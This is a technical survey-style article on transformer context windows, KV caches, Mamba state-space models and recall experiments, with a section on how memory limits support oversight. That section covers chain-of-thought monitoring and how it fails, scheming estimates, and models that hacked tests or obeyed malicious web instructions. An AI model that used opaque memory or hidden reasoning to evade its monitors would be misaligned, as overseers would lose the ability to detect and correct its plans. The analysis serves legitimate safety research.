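# Recurrent, state-space and test-time-learning language models, their memory limits and their oversight

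## Context windows as working memory, and what could replace them

A large language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. It processes text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words. It writes an answer one token at a time, adding each new token to the text it uses to predict the next. Nearly all leading models are transformers, a design that researchers at Google published in 2017. A transformer can take only a limited number of tokens into account at once, called its context window. Text outside the window has no effect on what the model writes next.

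Recurrent, state-space and test-time-learning models are alternatives to this design. Some compress what they have read into a fixed-size memory, while others change their own weights, the numbers learned in training, as they read. Both kinds can keep reading indefinitely. Researchers pursue these designs mainly because transformers need a lot of computation to process long texts. The designs also matter for safety because some arguments that people can supervise AI agents assume that an agent forgets whatever it has not written down.

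### Attention, the KV cache and the cost of length

Attention is the operation that brings earlier text to bear on the current token. In each layer of a transformer, every token gets three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. To process token *i*, the layer multiplies that token's query with the key of every token up to and including *i*, turns the results into shares that add up to one, and adds up the values in those proportions:

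*o*ᵢ = Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ *v*ⱼ, where *a*ᵢⱼ = exp(*q*ᵢ·*k*ⱼ / √*d*) / Σₘ exp(*q*ᵢ·*k*ₘ / √*d*)

Here *j* and *m* run from 1 to *i*, and *d* is the length of a key. A token whose key matches the query well supplies most of the output. The operation is in effect a lookup by content, so the model can use a name on page 3 of a document to answer a question on page 300, provided both pages are in the window.

The keys and values of past tokens stay the same as the text grows, so the software stores them in a KV cache instead of recomputing them. A model might have 64 layers, each of which stores keys and values for 8 attention heads (parallel copies of the operation), with 128 numbers per head at two bytes a number. Each token would then add 2 × 64 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 262,144 bytes to the cache. A text of 100,000 tokens would fill about 26 gigabytes, and a text of a million tokens about 262 gigabytes, more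 than three 80-gigabyte accelerator chips can hold.

Computation grows faster than storage. Token *i* needs *i* comparisons, so a text of *n* tokens needs *n*(*n* + 1)/2 comparisons in each head. That is about half a million for a thousand tokens and about 500 billion for a million. Engineers have found many ways to reduce this computation, such as letting a token attend to only some of its predecessors. But with full attention, the number of comparisons still grows roughly with the square of the text's length, which is partly why developers set a maximum length.

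The survey *Memory for Large Language Models* (Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes attention as a working memory bounded by the context window. It classes the KV cache as short-term memory, which keeps fine detail about each token with little compression but is limited by the window, the storage budget or the length of the session.

The cache consists of numbers that nobody can read directly, but a transformer computes all of them from the tokens in its window. If an operator deletes the cache and feeds in the same text, the model recomputes the same cache, apart from rounding differences. Anyone who has the text therefore has everything that went into the cache, even if they cannot tell how the model interpreted it.

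### Working past the window with notes

An agent is a model that software runs in a loop. The software gives the model tools, such as a command line, and feeds the results back as text. On a long job, the text eventually nears the limit of the context window. The software then usually has the model summarize the work so far, clears the window and starts again with the summary at the top. Many agents also keep notes in files, such as a task list or a log of failed fixes, and reopen them as needed.

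The summaries and notes are normally in ordinary language because the model has to read them back like any other text. A developer can open, search or archive them, or have a second model check them. They are also lossy, so if a summary leaves out a failed fix, the agent may well try it again.

Measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, give a rough idea of how much work agents now do in this way. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the time people take. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 percent. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By November 2026 the pace was faster. *AI R&D-relevant model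 capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months and horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers.

The trend is more certain than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere between about 12 and 62 hours. Most of the human times in the new set of tasks are estimates, according to the news report *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). The report also gives much shorter horizons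 for everyday work, which the writer Ramez Naam calculated from internal data published by OpenAI and Google DeepMind. He found horizons of about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI, both at an 80 percent success rate, which is stricter than METR's 50 percent.

A horizon of 27 hours refers to tasks that would take people about 27 hours. Agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The figure doesn't measure tokens, but it is relevant to memory because of what METR counts as a long task. Debugging a complex system counts, because each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. Searching ten million words for one fact doesn't, since many people could share the search. So longer horizons are some evidence that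 agents can carry what they have learned from one stage of a job to the next, by holding it in the context window or by writing it down.

### The safety argument

A limit on memory looks like a plain defect. For an overseer it has a use, which can be set out in four steps:

1. A model can plan only over information that it holds while it is planning.
2. Apart from what training left in its weights, a transformer holds only what is in its context window.
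3. To keep anything for longer, it has to write it down and read it again later.
4. Overseers can read what it writes.

If all four hold, a model cannot pursue a long scheme against its overseers without leaving a written record. This argument relies on the working-memory bound, which is the limit that a finite context window places on what a model can use at once without written notes.

The scenario *AI 2027*, in a passage quoted in the forum post *An idea for avoiding neuralese architectures*, compares present models to a person with short-term memory loss who has to keep writing thoughts on paper to know what is going on. "Neuralese" is the informal name for reasoning that a model does in its internal numbers instead of in words. The scenario treats removing the need to write thoughts down as a breakthrough in capability, but this would also deprive overseers of a written record of the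 model's reasoning.

In *How will we update about scheming?*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) estimated a chance of about 25 percent that the first AIs able to replace top human experts would be scheming. A scheming AI is a misaligned AI that seeks power and plots against its creators, for example by pretending to share their aims. Greenblatt thinks this probability depends strongly on the AIs' architecture. A system with an opaque long-term memory could store a plan there that its overseers cannot inspect.

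The best-known version of the case concerns the chain of thought, the text a model writes as it reasons before it answers. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) make this case in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a joint paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations. They argue that on sufficiently difficult tasks a transformer must use the chain of thought as working memory, and that people can by default understand it.

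Their reason concerns the depth of the network, whereas the four steps above depend on the length of the window. A transformer passes information upward through its layers as it processes a token. A result from a late layer can reach an early layer only if the model writes a token, which then enters at the bottom. A chain of reasoning with more consecutive steps than the layers can perform must therefore pass through text at some point. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), a Google DeepMind paper, points out that added recurrence should loosen this constraint.

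Two claims therefore support the same conclusion. One is about how long a model can reason without writing, the other about how long it can remember without writing, and a new design could invalidate either without affecting the other. A disagreement in the comments on the forum post *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* depends on this distinction. A commenter argued that continual learning, in which a model keeps learning after release and the effects persist into later sessions, resembles neuralese because it preserves information in an inscrutable form, whereas notes preserve it in text. The post's author was less worried, arguing that a model too shallow to work out internally how to subvert its safety measures would still have to reason in writing, wherever it had learned the relevant facts. The author allowed one exception, for a model that comes across a complete strategy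 in its data.

That reply is sound for a memory that only stores facts, but weaker for one that the model keeps revising, with each revision building on the last. Such a memory could let the model reason at length without putting the reasoning into text. Whether a given design allows this depends on how its updates work.

### What monitoring can catch

A chain-of-thought monitor is an automated system that reads a model's reasoning and flags what looks suspicious or harmful. The developer can then block the action, substitute a safer one or examine the case more closely. Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect such a monitor to work. A model needs to write out its reasoning on hard tasks, and it often does so on easier ones because of a tendency it acquired in training. The second reason is less dependable, since a model might learn that its reasoning is being read, or training might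 reward shorter reasoning.

Models that exploited flaws in their tests or obeyed malicious instructions on a web page have often said so in their reasoning, in phrases as blunt as "Let's hack". Monitors that read the reasoning have caught misbehaviour more effectively than monitors that saw only the actions. Korbak adds in a talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, that models often fail to keep information out of their reasoning even when instructed to. It is unclear how much of this happens because models need to write out their reasoning and how much is habit. If it is mostly habit, it could fade in later models without any change of architecture.

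The joint paper describes several ways that monitoring a model's written reasoning could fail. The written reasoning can be harmless while the incriminating part stays in the network's internal activity, and some dangerous acts may need little reasoning at all. The text could also drift away from readable English as developers scale up reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct results however it reaches them. If developers train a model to produce reasoning that looks good, the text may stop reflecting how the model makes decisions. The paper also lists new architectures as a threat, and Korbak calls a move away from transformers probably the most worrying of these threats. Korbak and colleagues want developers to measure how monitorable their models are and publish the results in system cards, the documents that accompany a release. They also suggest that a developer weigh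 whether to go ahead with an architecture whose reasoning nobody can monitor, and record the decision if it deploys the model.

### The objection from notes

The main objection to the working-memory bound is that agents can already extend it with notes. Agents with finite windows complete tasks that take a skilled person days, and in principle a folder of notes could support a project that lasts for months, because the agent has to fit only the relevant pages into its window at any one time. The bound is therefore a weak limit on how far ahead a model can plan, and it gets weaker as models become better at deciding what to write down.

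The objection does not apply to the last two steps of the argument. An agent that uses notes to plan for months produces months of notes. The overseer is protected because this memory is legible, and the size of the window matters only because it makes writing necessary. A larger window changes less than one might expect because its contents are still text, but it does give the model more room for inferences it never writes down. The commenter on *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* also made this point, saying that unreadable thinking in a transformer can already span the whole text through attention, though it has to stay shallow.

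Notes help with oversight only if a person or program reads them, and a busy agent can produce far more than a person will read. The notes also have to mean what they appear to mean and include whatever would alarm a reader. But a plan can persist across sessions without notes if every copy of the model, having the same weights, would arrive at it afresh from the same situation.

Developers still have a motive to replace notes. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, roughly the size of one number inside the network, while the internal state that produced it contains thousands of such numbers. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* lists this loss of information first among the reasons to expect a move away from text. Its author also doubts that companies would keep readable reasoning for long if unreadable reasoning proved much more capable.

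### Three replacements and four questions

Three kinds of mechanism could take over some of the work that the cache and the notes do now.

- **Recurrent state:** the model carries a fixed-size set of numbers from token to token and updates it at each one, in place of a cache that grows.
- **Weight changes within a session:** the model takes learning steps on the text as it reads, a method known as test-time training, and the changes last only as long as the session.
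- **Weight changes that persist:** the model keeps what it has learned and starts the next session with different weights, which is continual learning.

Zhoubian and colleagues identify the main risks of a recurrent state as information loss through compression and interference between stored items. For memories that a model writes through learning steps, they instead list drift, instability, and a mismatch between the goal of the learning step and what the user needs.

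Their survey compares designs by what a model stores, how it updates the store and how long the contents last. Oversight needs a slightly different set of questions, and four are enough for every architecture: what is stored, how much, for how long, and who can read it. For a transformer with notes, the answers are as follows.

| Store | What it holds | How much | For how long | Who can read it |
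|---|---|---|---|---|
| KV cache | A key and a value per token in each attention head | Grows with the text, up to the window | Usually the session | Specialists, in part; anyone can read the text behind it |
| Summaries and note files | Text the model chose to write | No fixed limit, but the model can use only a windowful at once | Until someone deletes them | Anyone with access |
| Trained weights | What the model learned in training | Fixed | Until the developer retrains or replaces the model | Specialists, in small part |

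Only the weights and the notes last from one session to the next. The weights stay fixed while the model is in use, and anyone with access can read the notes. Continual learning would add a kind of memory that also persists, but changes with use and is hard to read.

The length of text a model accepts is a poor guide to how much of it the model retains. A transformer with a full window either rejects further text or drops some of what it has. A recurrent model always accepts the next token, and its state takes up the same space after a billion tokens as after a thousand. Zhoubian and colleagues count such a state as long-term memory because its influence can extend over very long sequences, and they describe its contents as a compressed summary. Compression loses information, and a state of fixed size provably cannot reproduce arbitrary texts beyond a certain length. A developer who advertises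 unlimited context may therefore be right about the input, but the model may still give the wrong wording when a user asks it to quote a clause from the first page.

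## Mamba and its fixed-size state

Language models with a fixed-size memory are older than the transformer. A recurrent neural network carries such a memory, its hidden state, from each token to the next. At every token it combines the old state with the new input and passes the result through a nonlinear function such as tanh, which maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. The best-known design is the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1997. Google moved its translation service to LSTMs in 2016.

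Transformers displaced these recurrent networks within a few years, largely because transformers were quicker to train. A recurrent network needs the state after token 999 before it can compute the state after token 1,000, so it has to process a training text one token at a time, even on a chip that can do thousands of operations at once. A transformer processes all the tokens in a training text in parallel.

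Recurrent networks also had trouble learning connections between distant words. Training works out how much each earlier step contributed to an error, and for a word far back in the text that contribution is a product with one factor for every token in between. If most factors are below one, the product shrinks towards zero and the network learns almost nothing about the connection. LSTMs slow this shrinking with learned gates that control what enters and leaves the state. Attention avoids the problem because it links any two tokens in a single step.

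State-space models (SSMs) bring back recurrence in a form that chips can process in parallel. Mamba is the best-known family, with versions from 2023, 2024 and 2026.

### The recurrence

Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, write the general form as two equations:

*h*ₜ = *A*ₜ*h*ₜ₋₁ + *B*ₜ*x*ₜ

*y*ₜ = *C*ₜᵀ*h*ₜ

Here *x*ₜ is one of the numbers that represent token *t* when it enters the layer, and the layer runs the same recurrence on each of the others. The state *h*ₜ is a list of *N* numbers. The matrix *A*ₜ sets how much of the old state the layer keeps, *B*ₜ sets how the input enters the state, and *C*ₜ sets how the layer computes the output *y*ₜ from it. Unlike an LSTM, an SSM applies no nonlinear function between one state and the next. The nonlinear steps come between layers.

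If *A*ₜ is fixed at 0.9, the layer keeps nine tenths of its state at each token. An input's contribution to the state then halves in about seven tokens, and after 50 tokens it has shrunk to 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005, of its original size. With a factor of 0.999, the contribution would still be at 0.95 after 50 tokens and 0.37 after a thousand, but commas and filler words would persist just as long, because a fixed factor applies the same decay to every input.

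### Selectivity

Earlier state-space models, such as S4, used the same *A*, *B* and *C* at every token. Gu and Dao (2023) argued in *Mamba* that this was why they did poorly on text. They proposed selectivity, which means computing *B*ₜ, *C*ₜ and a step size Δₜ from the current token. The step size sets the decay factor, exp(Δₜ*A*), where *A* is a fixed negative number, and also scales the input. With *A* = −1, a step size of 0.001 keeps 99.9 percent of the state and adds almost nothing. A step size of 5 erases more than 99 percent of the state and gives the new token a large weight.

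In the simplest case, a state of one number, Gu and Dao show that the update becomes

*h*ₜ = (1 − *g*ₜ)*h*ₜ₋₁ + *g*ₜ*x*ₜ

where *g*ₜ is a gate between 0 and 1, much like those in older recurrent networks. If the gate stays at zero for 50 tokens, an earlier input survives them intact, where a fixed factor of 0.9 would have left half a percent. A gate of one clears the state, which is useful at the boundary between two unrelated documents.

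Mamba's gate can depend on the current token and on whatever lower layers have mixed into it, but not on the state of its own layer. It also can't depend on a question that comes later. If the model reads a contract before a user asks about clause 14, it has to select what to keep as it reads, whereas a transformer can look up the clause afterwards.

Gu and Dao tested selectivity on selective copying, a task in which a model must reproduce certain tokens scattered at random among fillers. A plain S4 layer scored 18.3 percent, and the same layer with selection scored 97.0 percent. The complete Mamba design scored 99.8 percent, but 56.4 percent when a plain S4 layer replaced its selective one, so the gain came mostly from selection.

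A second task, induction heads, requires a model that has seen "Harry Potter" to predict "Potter" the next time "Harry" appears. A small Mamba model trained on sequences of 256 tokens solved it perfectly at every length up to 1,048,576 tokens. No other method in the comparison worked beyond twice its training length. Because the vocabulary had 16 symbols and the model had to retain only the relevant token, the result shows that Mamba can ignore a million irrelevant tokens but is not evidence that it can remember that many.

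Mamba with 2.8 billion parameters averaged 63.3 percent on ordinary language tests. Pythia, a family of transformers trained on the same 300 billion tokens, averaged 59.1 percent at the same size and 61.7 percent with 6.9 billion parameters.

### The parallel scan

Selectivity rules out a fast way to compute the recurrence. When *A*, *B* and *C* are fixed, a developer can rewrite the whole recurrence as a convolution, which slides one fixed pattern along the text and runs quickly on chips. With selectivity, the factors change from token to token, so no single pattern fits the whole text.

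Mamba uses a parallel scan instead, which relies on the missing nonlinearity. Each token turns the old state *h* into *ah* + *b*, with its own *a* and *b*. Two tokens in a row give

*a*₂(*a*₁*h* + *b*₁) + *b*₂ = (*a*₂*a*₁)*h* + (*a*₂*b*₁ + *b*₂)

which has the same form again. The chip can therefore merge tokens 1 and 2, tokens 3 and 4 and so on, all at the same time and without knowing the state that any pair starts from. It then merges the pairs into fours and the fours into eights. A text of 1,024 tokens takes ten such rounds, plus about as many to fill in the states in between, instead of 1,024 steps in sequence. Two tanh steps do not collapse into one in this way, which is why LSTMs could not use the same method.

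Merging takes little computation only if *A*ₜ has a simple structure. Mamba's matrices are diagonal, so each number in the state has its own decay factor and the merge is ordinary multiplication. The states for all tokens take up many times more memory than the text's own representation, so Mamba's software keeps them in the chip's small, fast memory and recomputes them when they are needed again during training. On an A100 accelerator, this implementation ran up to three times faster than earlier methods.

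### Mamba-2 and linear attention

The recurrence also turns out to be close to attention. Written out as a sum over all past tokens, with a single decay factor *a*ₜ per token, the output is

*y*ₜ = Σⱼ (*C*ₜ·*B*ⱼ)(*a*ₜ*a*ₜ₋₁ ⋯ *a*ⱼ₊₁) *x*ⱼ

This resembles the formula for attention, with *C*ₜ as the query, *B*ⱼ as the key and *x*ⱼ as the value. But it has no softmax step to turn the matches into weights that add up to one, and a product of decay factors shrinks the contribution of older tokens. If every decay factor equals one, the formula is plain linear attention, which a model can compute as a recurrence over a fixed-size matrix. Ordinary attention can't be reduced to such a matrix because softmax requires every match separately.

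Dao and Gu built Mamba-2 on this equivalence. It divides a text into chunks, compares all pairs of tokens within each chunk as attention would, and passes a state from chunk to chunk as a recurrence would. Most of the computation is then matrix multiplication, which accelerators do fastest. The layer ran two to eight times faster than Mamba's scan and allowed a state at least eight times as large with little slowdown. It matched the speed of a well-optimised attention program at about 2,000 tokens and was six times faster at 16,000.

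In exchange, Mamba-2 loses some flexibility. All the numbers in one head's state decay at the same rate, whereas each number in the first Mamba's state had its own rate. Even so, *Mamba-3 Part 1*, a blog post from the Mamba team, reports that most architectures have switched to Mamba-2 since its release.

### Mamba-3

Mamba-2 was designed mainly for training speed. In *Mamba-3*, Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026) made three changes to improve inference, which reasoning models and agents have made a much larger share of total cost.

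**Exponential-trapezoidal discretisation.** State-space models come from control engineering, where the input is a continuous signal and the state follows a differential equation. Text arrives in separate steps, so the layer has to approximate what the input adds between one step and the next. Earlier Mambas used only the newest input. Mamba-3 uses a weighted average of the newest and the previous one, with a weight that depends on the token:

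*h*ₜ = *α*ₜ*h*ₜ₋₁ + *β*ₜ*B*ₜ₋₁*x*ₜ₋₁ + *γ*ₜ*B*ₜ*x*ₜ

Each update thus blends two neighbouring tokens. This blending and the learned offsets added to *B* and *C* together let the team remove the short convolution, a separate component that most recurrent language models need. In a model with 440 million parameters, the new rule alone lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 16.68 to 16.49. Adding the offsets lowered it further, to 15.72, and accounted for most of the gain.

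Mamba-3 uses a complex-valued state for state tracking. Multiplying by a complex number can rotate a value as well as shrink it. Mamba-3 treats the numbers in its state as pairs and rotates each pair by an angle that depends on the token.

**Multi-input, multi-output form.** When a recurrent model generates text, the chip spends most of its time moving the state in and out of memory. A Mamba layer performs about 2.5 operations per byte moved, while an H100 accelerator can perform about 295 in matrix multiplication. Mamba-3's optional multi-input, multi-output (MIMO) version uses some of this idle computing capacity. At each token, it writes four inputs into the state and reads four outputs, instead of one of each, without enlarging the state. Generation takes only slightly longer, but the training software runs about half as fast.

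Lahoti and colleagues trained every model in their comparison on the same 100 billion tokens, in sequences of about 2,000. The table gives average accuracy in percent on seven standard language tests. Gated DeltaNet is a competing recurrent design.

| Parameters | Transformer | Gated DeltaNet | Mamba-2 | Mamba-3 | Mamba-3 MIMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 million | 42.8 | 43.2 | 42.9 | 43.4 | 43.5 |
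| 440 million | 49.6 | 49.7 | 49.6 | 49.8 | 51.0 |
| 880 million | 52.8 | 53.7 | 53.4 | 54.4 | 55.3 |
| 1.5 billion | 55.4 | 55.8 | 55.7 | 56.4 | 57.6 |

At the largest size, the basic version of Mamba-3 scores 0.7 points higher than Mamba-2, and the MIMO version scores 1.9 points higher. At 180 million parameters, the advantage is only a few tenths of a point. All of these models are tiny by 2026 standards, and the tests use short texts, so the table is weak evidence of how a pure Mamba-3 would compare at the size of a leading model. On tests of extracting facts from a document, the pure Mamba models scored far below the transformer.

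The improvement in memory efficiency is clearer. At 440 million parameters, the MIMO version matched Mamba-2's perplexity with half the state size (64 instead of 128). The paper equates this with half the latency, but its timings on a larger model show a reduction of only about a third, from 0.203 to 0.137 milliseconds per generation step at the usual precision.

The speed comparison with a transformer ran a Mamba-3 model with 1.5 billion parameters against Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, on one H100 with 128 texts at once. With prompts of 16,384 tokens and outputs of the same length, Mamba-3 took 141 seconds and Llama took 977. With 512 tokens of each, both took about 4.4 seconds. Llama processed the long prompts faster, in 12 seconds against 16, so Mamba-3's whole advantage came from generation, where a transformer has to go through its growing cache for every new token. The difference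 would be much smaller for a single user. By the end of the long test, Llama's cache would need about 137 gigabytes for 128 texts, more than the card's 80, but only about one gigabyte for one text.

### State tracking and parity

State tracking means working out the current condition of a system from a series of changes, such as the position on a chessboard from a list of moves. The simplest case is parity, which asks whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. An LSTM can learn parity, but the first two versions of Mamba cannot learn it for strings of arbitrary length, however many layers they have.

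Mamba models cannot track whether a long input contains an odd or even number of ones, because their decay factors are always between 0 and 1. With a factor of 1, a layer could keep its whole state and count the ones, but the count would eventually outgrow the precision of the numbers, and the model would still have to learn to convert a large count into odd or even. With a factor below 1, a long run of ones pushes the state towards a fixed value, so 1,000 ones and 1,001 ones look the same. Grazzi, Siems and colleagues proved in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (2024) that no choice of positive factors avoids this failure at finite precision. Their proof also covers recurrent models whose matrices are not diagonal.

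A factor of −1 solves the problem. The state *h* starts at 0, becomes 1 − *h* when the input is a one, and stays the same when it is a zero, so it always equals the parity. The factor has to depend on the input, because it must be −1 for a one and 1 for a zero. *Parity Requires Unified Input Dependence and Negative Eigenvalues in SSMs* (2025) explains that older models with fixed negative factors therefore fail as well. When Grazzi and colleagues allowed Mamba factors down to −1 and trained it on strings of up to 40 digits, its accuracy on strings of up to 256 digits rose from chance level to perfect.

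Mamba-3 gets the same effect by rotation, since half a turn is the same as multiplying by −1. According to *Mamba-3 Part 2*, allowing negative factors directly would have meant rewriting the software, which works with the factors' logarithms. Rotation can also count in cycles longer than two. To keep a running total modulo 5, the layer turns the pair by a fifth of a circle for each unit. The software adds up the angles so far and rotates *B* and *C* instead of the state, which gives the same output with little extra computation. This method is borrowed from the way many transformers encode word order.

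Lahoti and colleagues tested this on tasks scored so that guessing earns about zero and a perfect result earns 100. Mamba-3 scored 100 on parity and 87.8 on modular arithmetic with brackets, while Mamba-2 scored 0.9 on both. Without its rotations, Mamba-3 scored 2.3 and 0.7 on the same tasks, so the complex state was responsible for the difference.

Rotations of this kind are still limited because their order doesn't affect the result. Turning 30 degrees and then 50 ends in the same place as turning 50 and then 30, but many real changes depend on order. With three cups, A, B and C, swapping the first two positions and then the last two gives B, C, A, while the reverse order gives C, A, B. Fujii and Yamakita (2026), in *Non-Commutative State Tracking with Input-Dependent Low-Rank Updates in Mamba-3*, trained models to track the order of five items as neighbouring items were swapped. After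 64 swaps, a Mamba-3 model with one block gave the right arrangement 0.78 percent of the time, no better than guessing at random among the 120 possible arrangements. A model with four blocks was right 52.86 percent of the time after 64 swaps, but only 2.28 percent after 128.

They then added a term that can reflect the state in a direction that depends on the input. The order of reflections affects the result, unlike the order of these rotations. One block with the new term scored 100 percent after 64 swaps and 99.61 percent after 128, though its accuracy declined on longer sequences. Gated DeltaNet, with its factors allowed to be negative, did as well or better. The weakness therefore comes from Mamba-3's update, not from fixed-size states in general.

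### How far a state can reason

Whether Mamba's state could host long reasoning that never appears in text depends on how the state is computed. Each state depends on the last, but the parallel scan collapses this chain into a few rounds of computation, so a longer text does not give the model proportionally more sequential steps for reasoning.

*On the Expressive Power and Limitations of Multi-Layer SSMs* (Zubić, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes this precise with a task that a person could do by remembering one value at a time. The input is a starting value followed by a series of lookup tables. The reader looks up the value in the first table, looks up the result in the second, and so on to the last. An SSM layer can't work this way because its update for each entry cannot depend on its own state, so it can't pick out the one entry that matters. The next layer up can, once the lower layer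 has passed on the result.

A proof shows that a model with *L* layers can follow *L* + 3 tables of *N* entries only if *d*²*p* grows at least in proportion to *N*/*L*³, where *d* is the number of values in each layer's state and *p* is the number of bits per value. A model with one more layer than there are tables can follow them with a single value per layer, at a precision that grows only with the logarithm of *N*. The result applies to worst cases. For states as large as those in working models, the formula rules out only enormous tables, so the failures with five items are better evidence of what Mamba-3 cannot do in practice.

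The paper also considers a model that writes out its reasoning. If the model starts writing only after it has read all the tables, the bound still holds, because it can use only its state, whereas a transformer could go back to the tables. If it may write while it reads, a single layer can follow any number of tables, since each intermediate result returns to it as new input. Pure state-space models thus still benefit from writing out long chains of reasoning, as the safety argument requires. However, the proof does not require this reasoning to be readable by people, since the "thought tokens" may be lists of numbers instead of words.

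### What a pure Mamba model stores

In a pure Mamba model, each layer stores a running mixture of all the tokens processed since the session began, weighted by the gates. These tokens all add to the same numbers, whereas a KV cache has a separate entry for each token. So an operator who wants to remove one paragraph's influence has to run the model again on the text without it.

The developer sets the size of Mamba's state when designing the model. Each Mamba-2 layer in NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super, which also has attention layers, holds 128 × 64 × 128 = 1,048,576 numbers, or about 2.1 megabytes at two bytes a number. One layer of the 64-layer transformer in the earlier example would fill the same space with the keys and values of 512 tokens. A model with 64 of these Mamba layers and no attention layers would hold about 134 megabytes after any length of text, while that transformer's cache would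 take up 26 gigabytes after 100,000 tokens. Copying experiments have measured how much of a long text a model can recover from such a small state.

The gates determine how long an item stays in the state, which can be anything from one token to the whole session. The state can also outlast the session, because an operator can save it to disk, load it a month later and continue without the original text. By default, the software overwrites the state as it processes text, so no record of its earlier contents remains unless someone has saved copies.

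Nobody can read the state directly, and attempts to decode it are at an early stage. But the state is completely determined by the model's weights and the tokens it has processed, so anyone who has both can recompute it. *ReplaySSM*, a method for running these models faster, does this on a small scale by keeping the most recent inputs and rebuilding the state from them when needed. An overseer who keeps complete logs therefore has everything that went into a Mamba model's memory, just as with a transformer. Unlike a transformer, though, a Mamba model can carry information past the end of a transformer's context window without using the logs or notes of its own.

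## Copying experiments and the recall limit of a fixed-size state

A counting argument gives the maximum length of arbitrary text that a model with a fixed-size state could repeat word for word. Trained models fall far short of this limit, mostly because of how they store information and what their training rewards.

### The counting argument

Suppose a recurrent model reads a text of *n* tokens and then has to write it out. When it starts writing, its state holds everything it has retained about the text. If two different texts lead to the same state, the model will write the same thing for both, and at least one copy will be wrong. To copy every possible text, the model therefore needs at least as many states as there are texts.

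A state of *b* bits can take at most 2ᵇ values, and a vocabulary of *V* tokens allows *V*ⁿ texts of length *n*. Exact copying therefore requires

2ᵇ ≥ *V*ⁿ, or *b* ≥ *n* log₂ *V*

A state of 16,384 numbers at 16 bits each has 262,144 bits. With a vocabulary of 2¹⁷ = 131,072 tokens, each token of random text takes 17 bits, so the state can store at most 262,144 / 17, or about 15,420 tokens. At 15,421 tokens, the model can copy at most one random text in 8,192 correctly, and each further token divides that maximum share by 131,072.

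The argument holds regardless of how the model updates its state, how many parameters it has or how long it computes. Good predictions raise the ceiling for ordinary prose, because the model has to store only what it could not have guessed. Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, measured an average loss of 2.39 nats, or about 3.45 bits, per token for a small transformer on most of the tokens in ordinary web text. With ideal compression at that rate, the same state could hold about 76,000 tokens of prose, though the ceiling would still be proportional to the size of the state.

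Large models have much bigger states than this example. The state of a single Mamba-2 layer in Nemotron 3 Super has roughly one million numbers, which can store at most about 987,000 random tokens. But models with more than enough capacity have failed on much shorter texts.

### Copying strings and searching phone books

Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, proved the counting limit for all models with a fixed-size state and compared them with transformers. They showed that a small two-layer transformer can copy very long random strings by finding the last few tokens it wrote in the input and writing the token that follows them there. This method fails only if the sequence it looks up occurs more than once. A transformer they trained seemed to work this way, since its accuracy dropped when they planted repeated sequences of five or more tokens.

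The team trained transformers and Mamba models with about 160 million parameters, and an LSTM with about 40 million, to copy strings of random letters. On strings of up to 300 letters, the transformers learned the task from about a hundredth as many examples as Mamba, and the LSTM never learned it. In another test, the team trained all the models on strings of up to 50 tokens until they copied them perfectly, then tested them on strings of up to 1,000. Mamba's share of perfect copies fell to zero almost as soon as the strings were longer than those in training. The transformers' share fell more gradually, and one transformer with a modified position encoding stayed almost perfect up to 1,000 tokens.

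Mamba had learned to copy strings of the lengths it was trained on, but not a method that worked for longer ones. Lack of space cannot explain this failure, because a string of 1,000 random letters contains about 4,700 bits, which would fit into 300 sixteen-bit numbers.

The order of the input also affected recall. In a lookup task, the model received a string and a short key taken from it, and had to return the tokens that followed the key. On strings longer than the 30 tokens it had trained on, Mamba did poorly when the key came after the string but perfectly when the key came first, because it could then ignore everything in the string until the key appeared.

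Jelassi and colleagues then tested Pythia transformers and Mamba models, with up to 2.8 billion parameters, that had already been trained on ordinary text. Each model read a made-up phone book and had to give the number for one name. With 70 or more entries, the smallest Pythia model, with 410 million parameters, did better than the largest Mamba. Yet Mamba was slightly better at predicting text than Pythia models of the same size, so the weakness did not show up in a standard measure of language modelling. The transformers were also better at copying passages from the web. When the team shuffled the words, which makes a passage harder to compress, both kinds of model got worse, and the largest Mamba failed on every string of 300 tokens.

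*An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (2024) repeated the phone-book test with 8-billion-parameter models. Mamba and Mamba-2 began to make mistakes once the input was longer than about 500 tokens. Their wrong answers often had several correct digits in the correct places because the state had kept an imprecise trace of the number. The study calls this "fuzzy memory".

### Why trained models stay below the ceiling

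One cause is the way these models store facts. Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, removed components from trained Mamba models one by one until they isolated the part that does the recall. This part represents each token as a direction and adds every key-value pair to one shared matrix. Multiplying the matrix by a key's direction gives back its value. A space of *N* dimensions can hold only *N* exactly perpendicular directions, but many more that are nearly perpendicular. When the directions are only nearly perpendicular, every other stored pair adds a little noise to the retrieved value.

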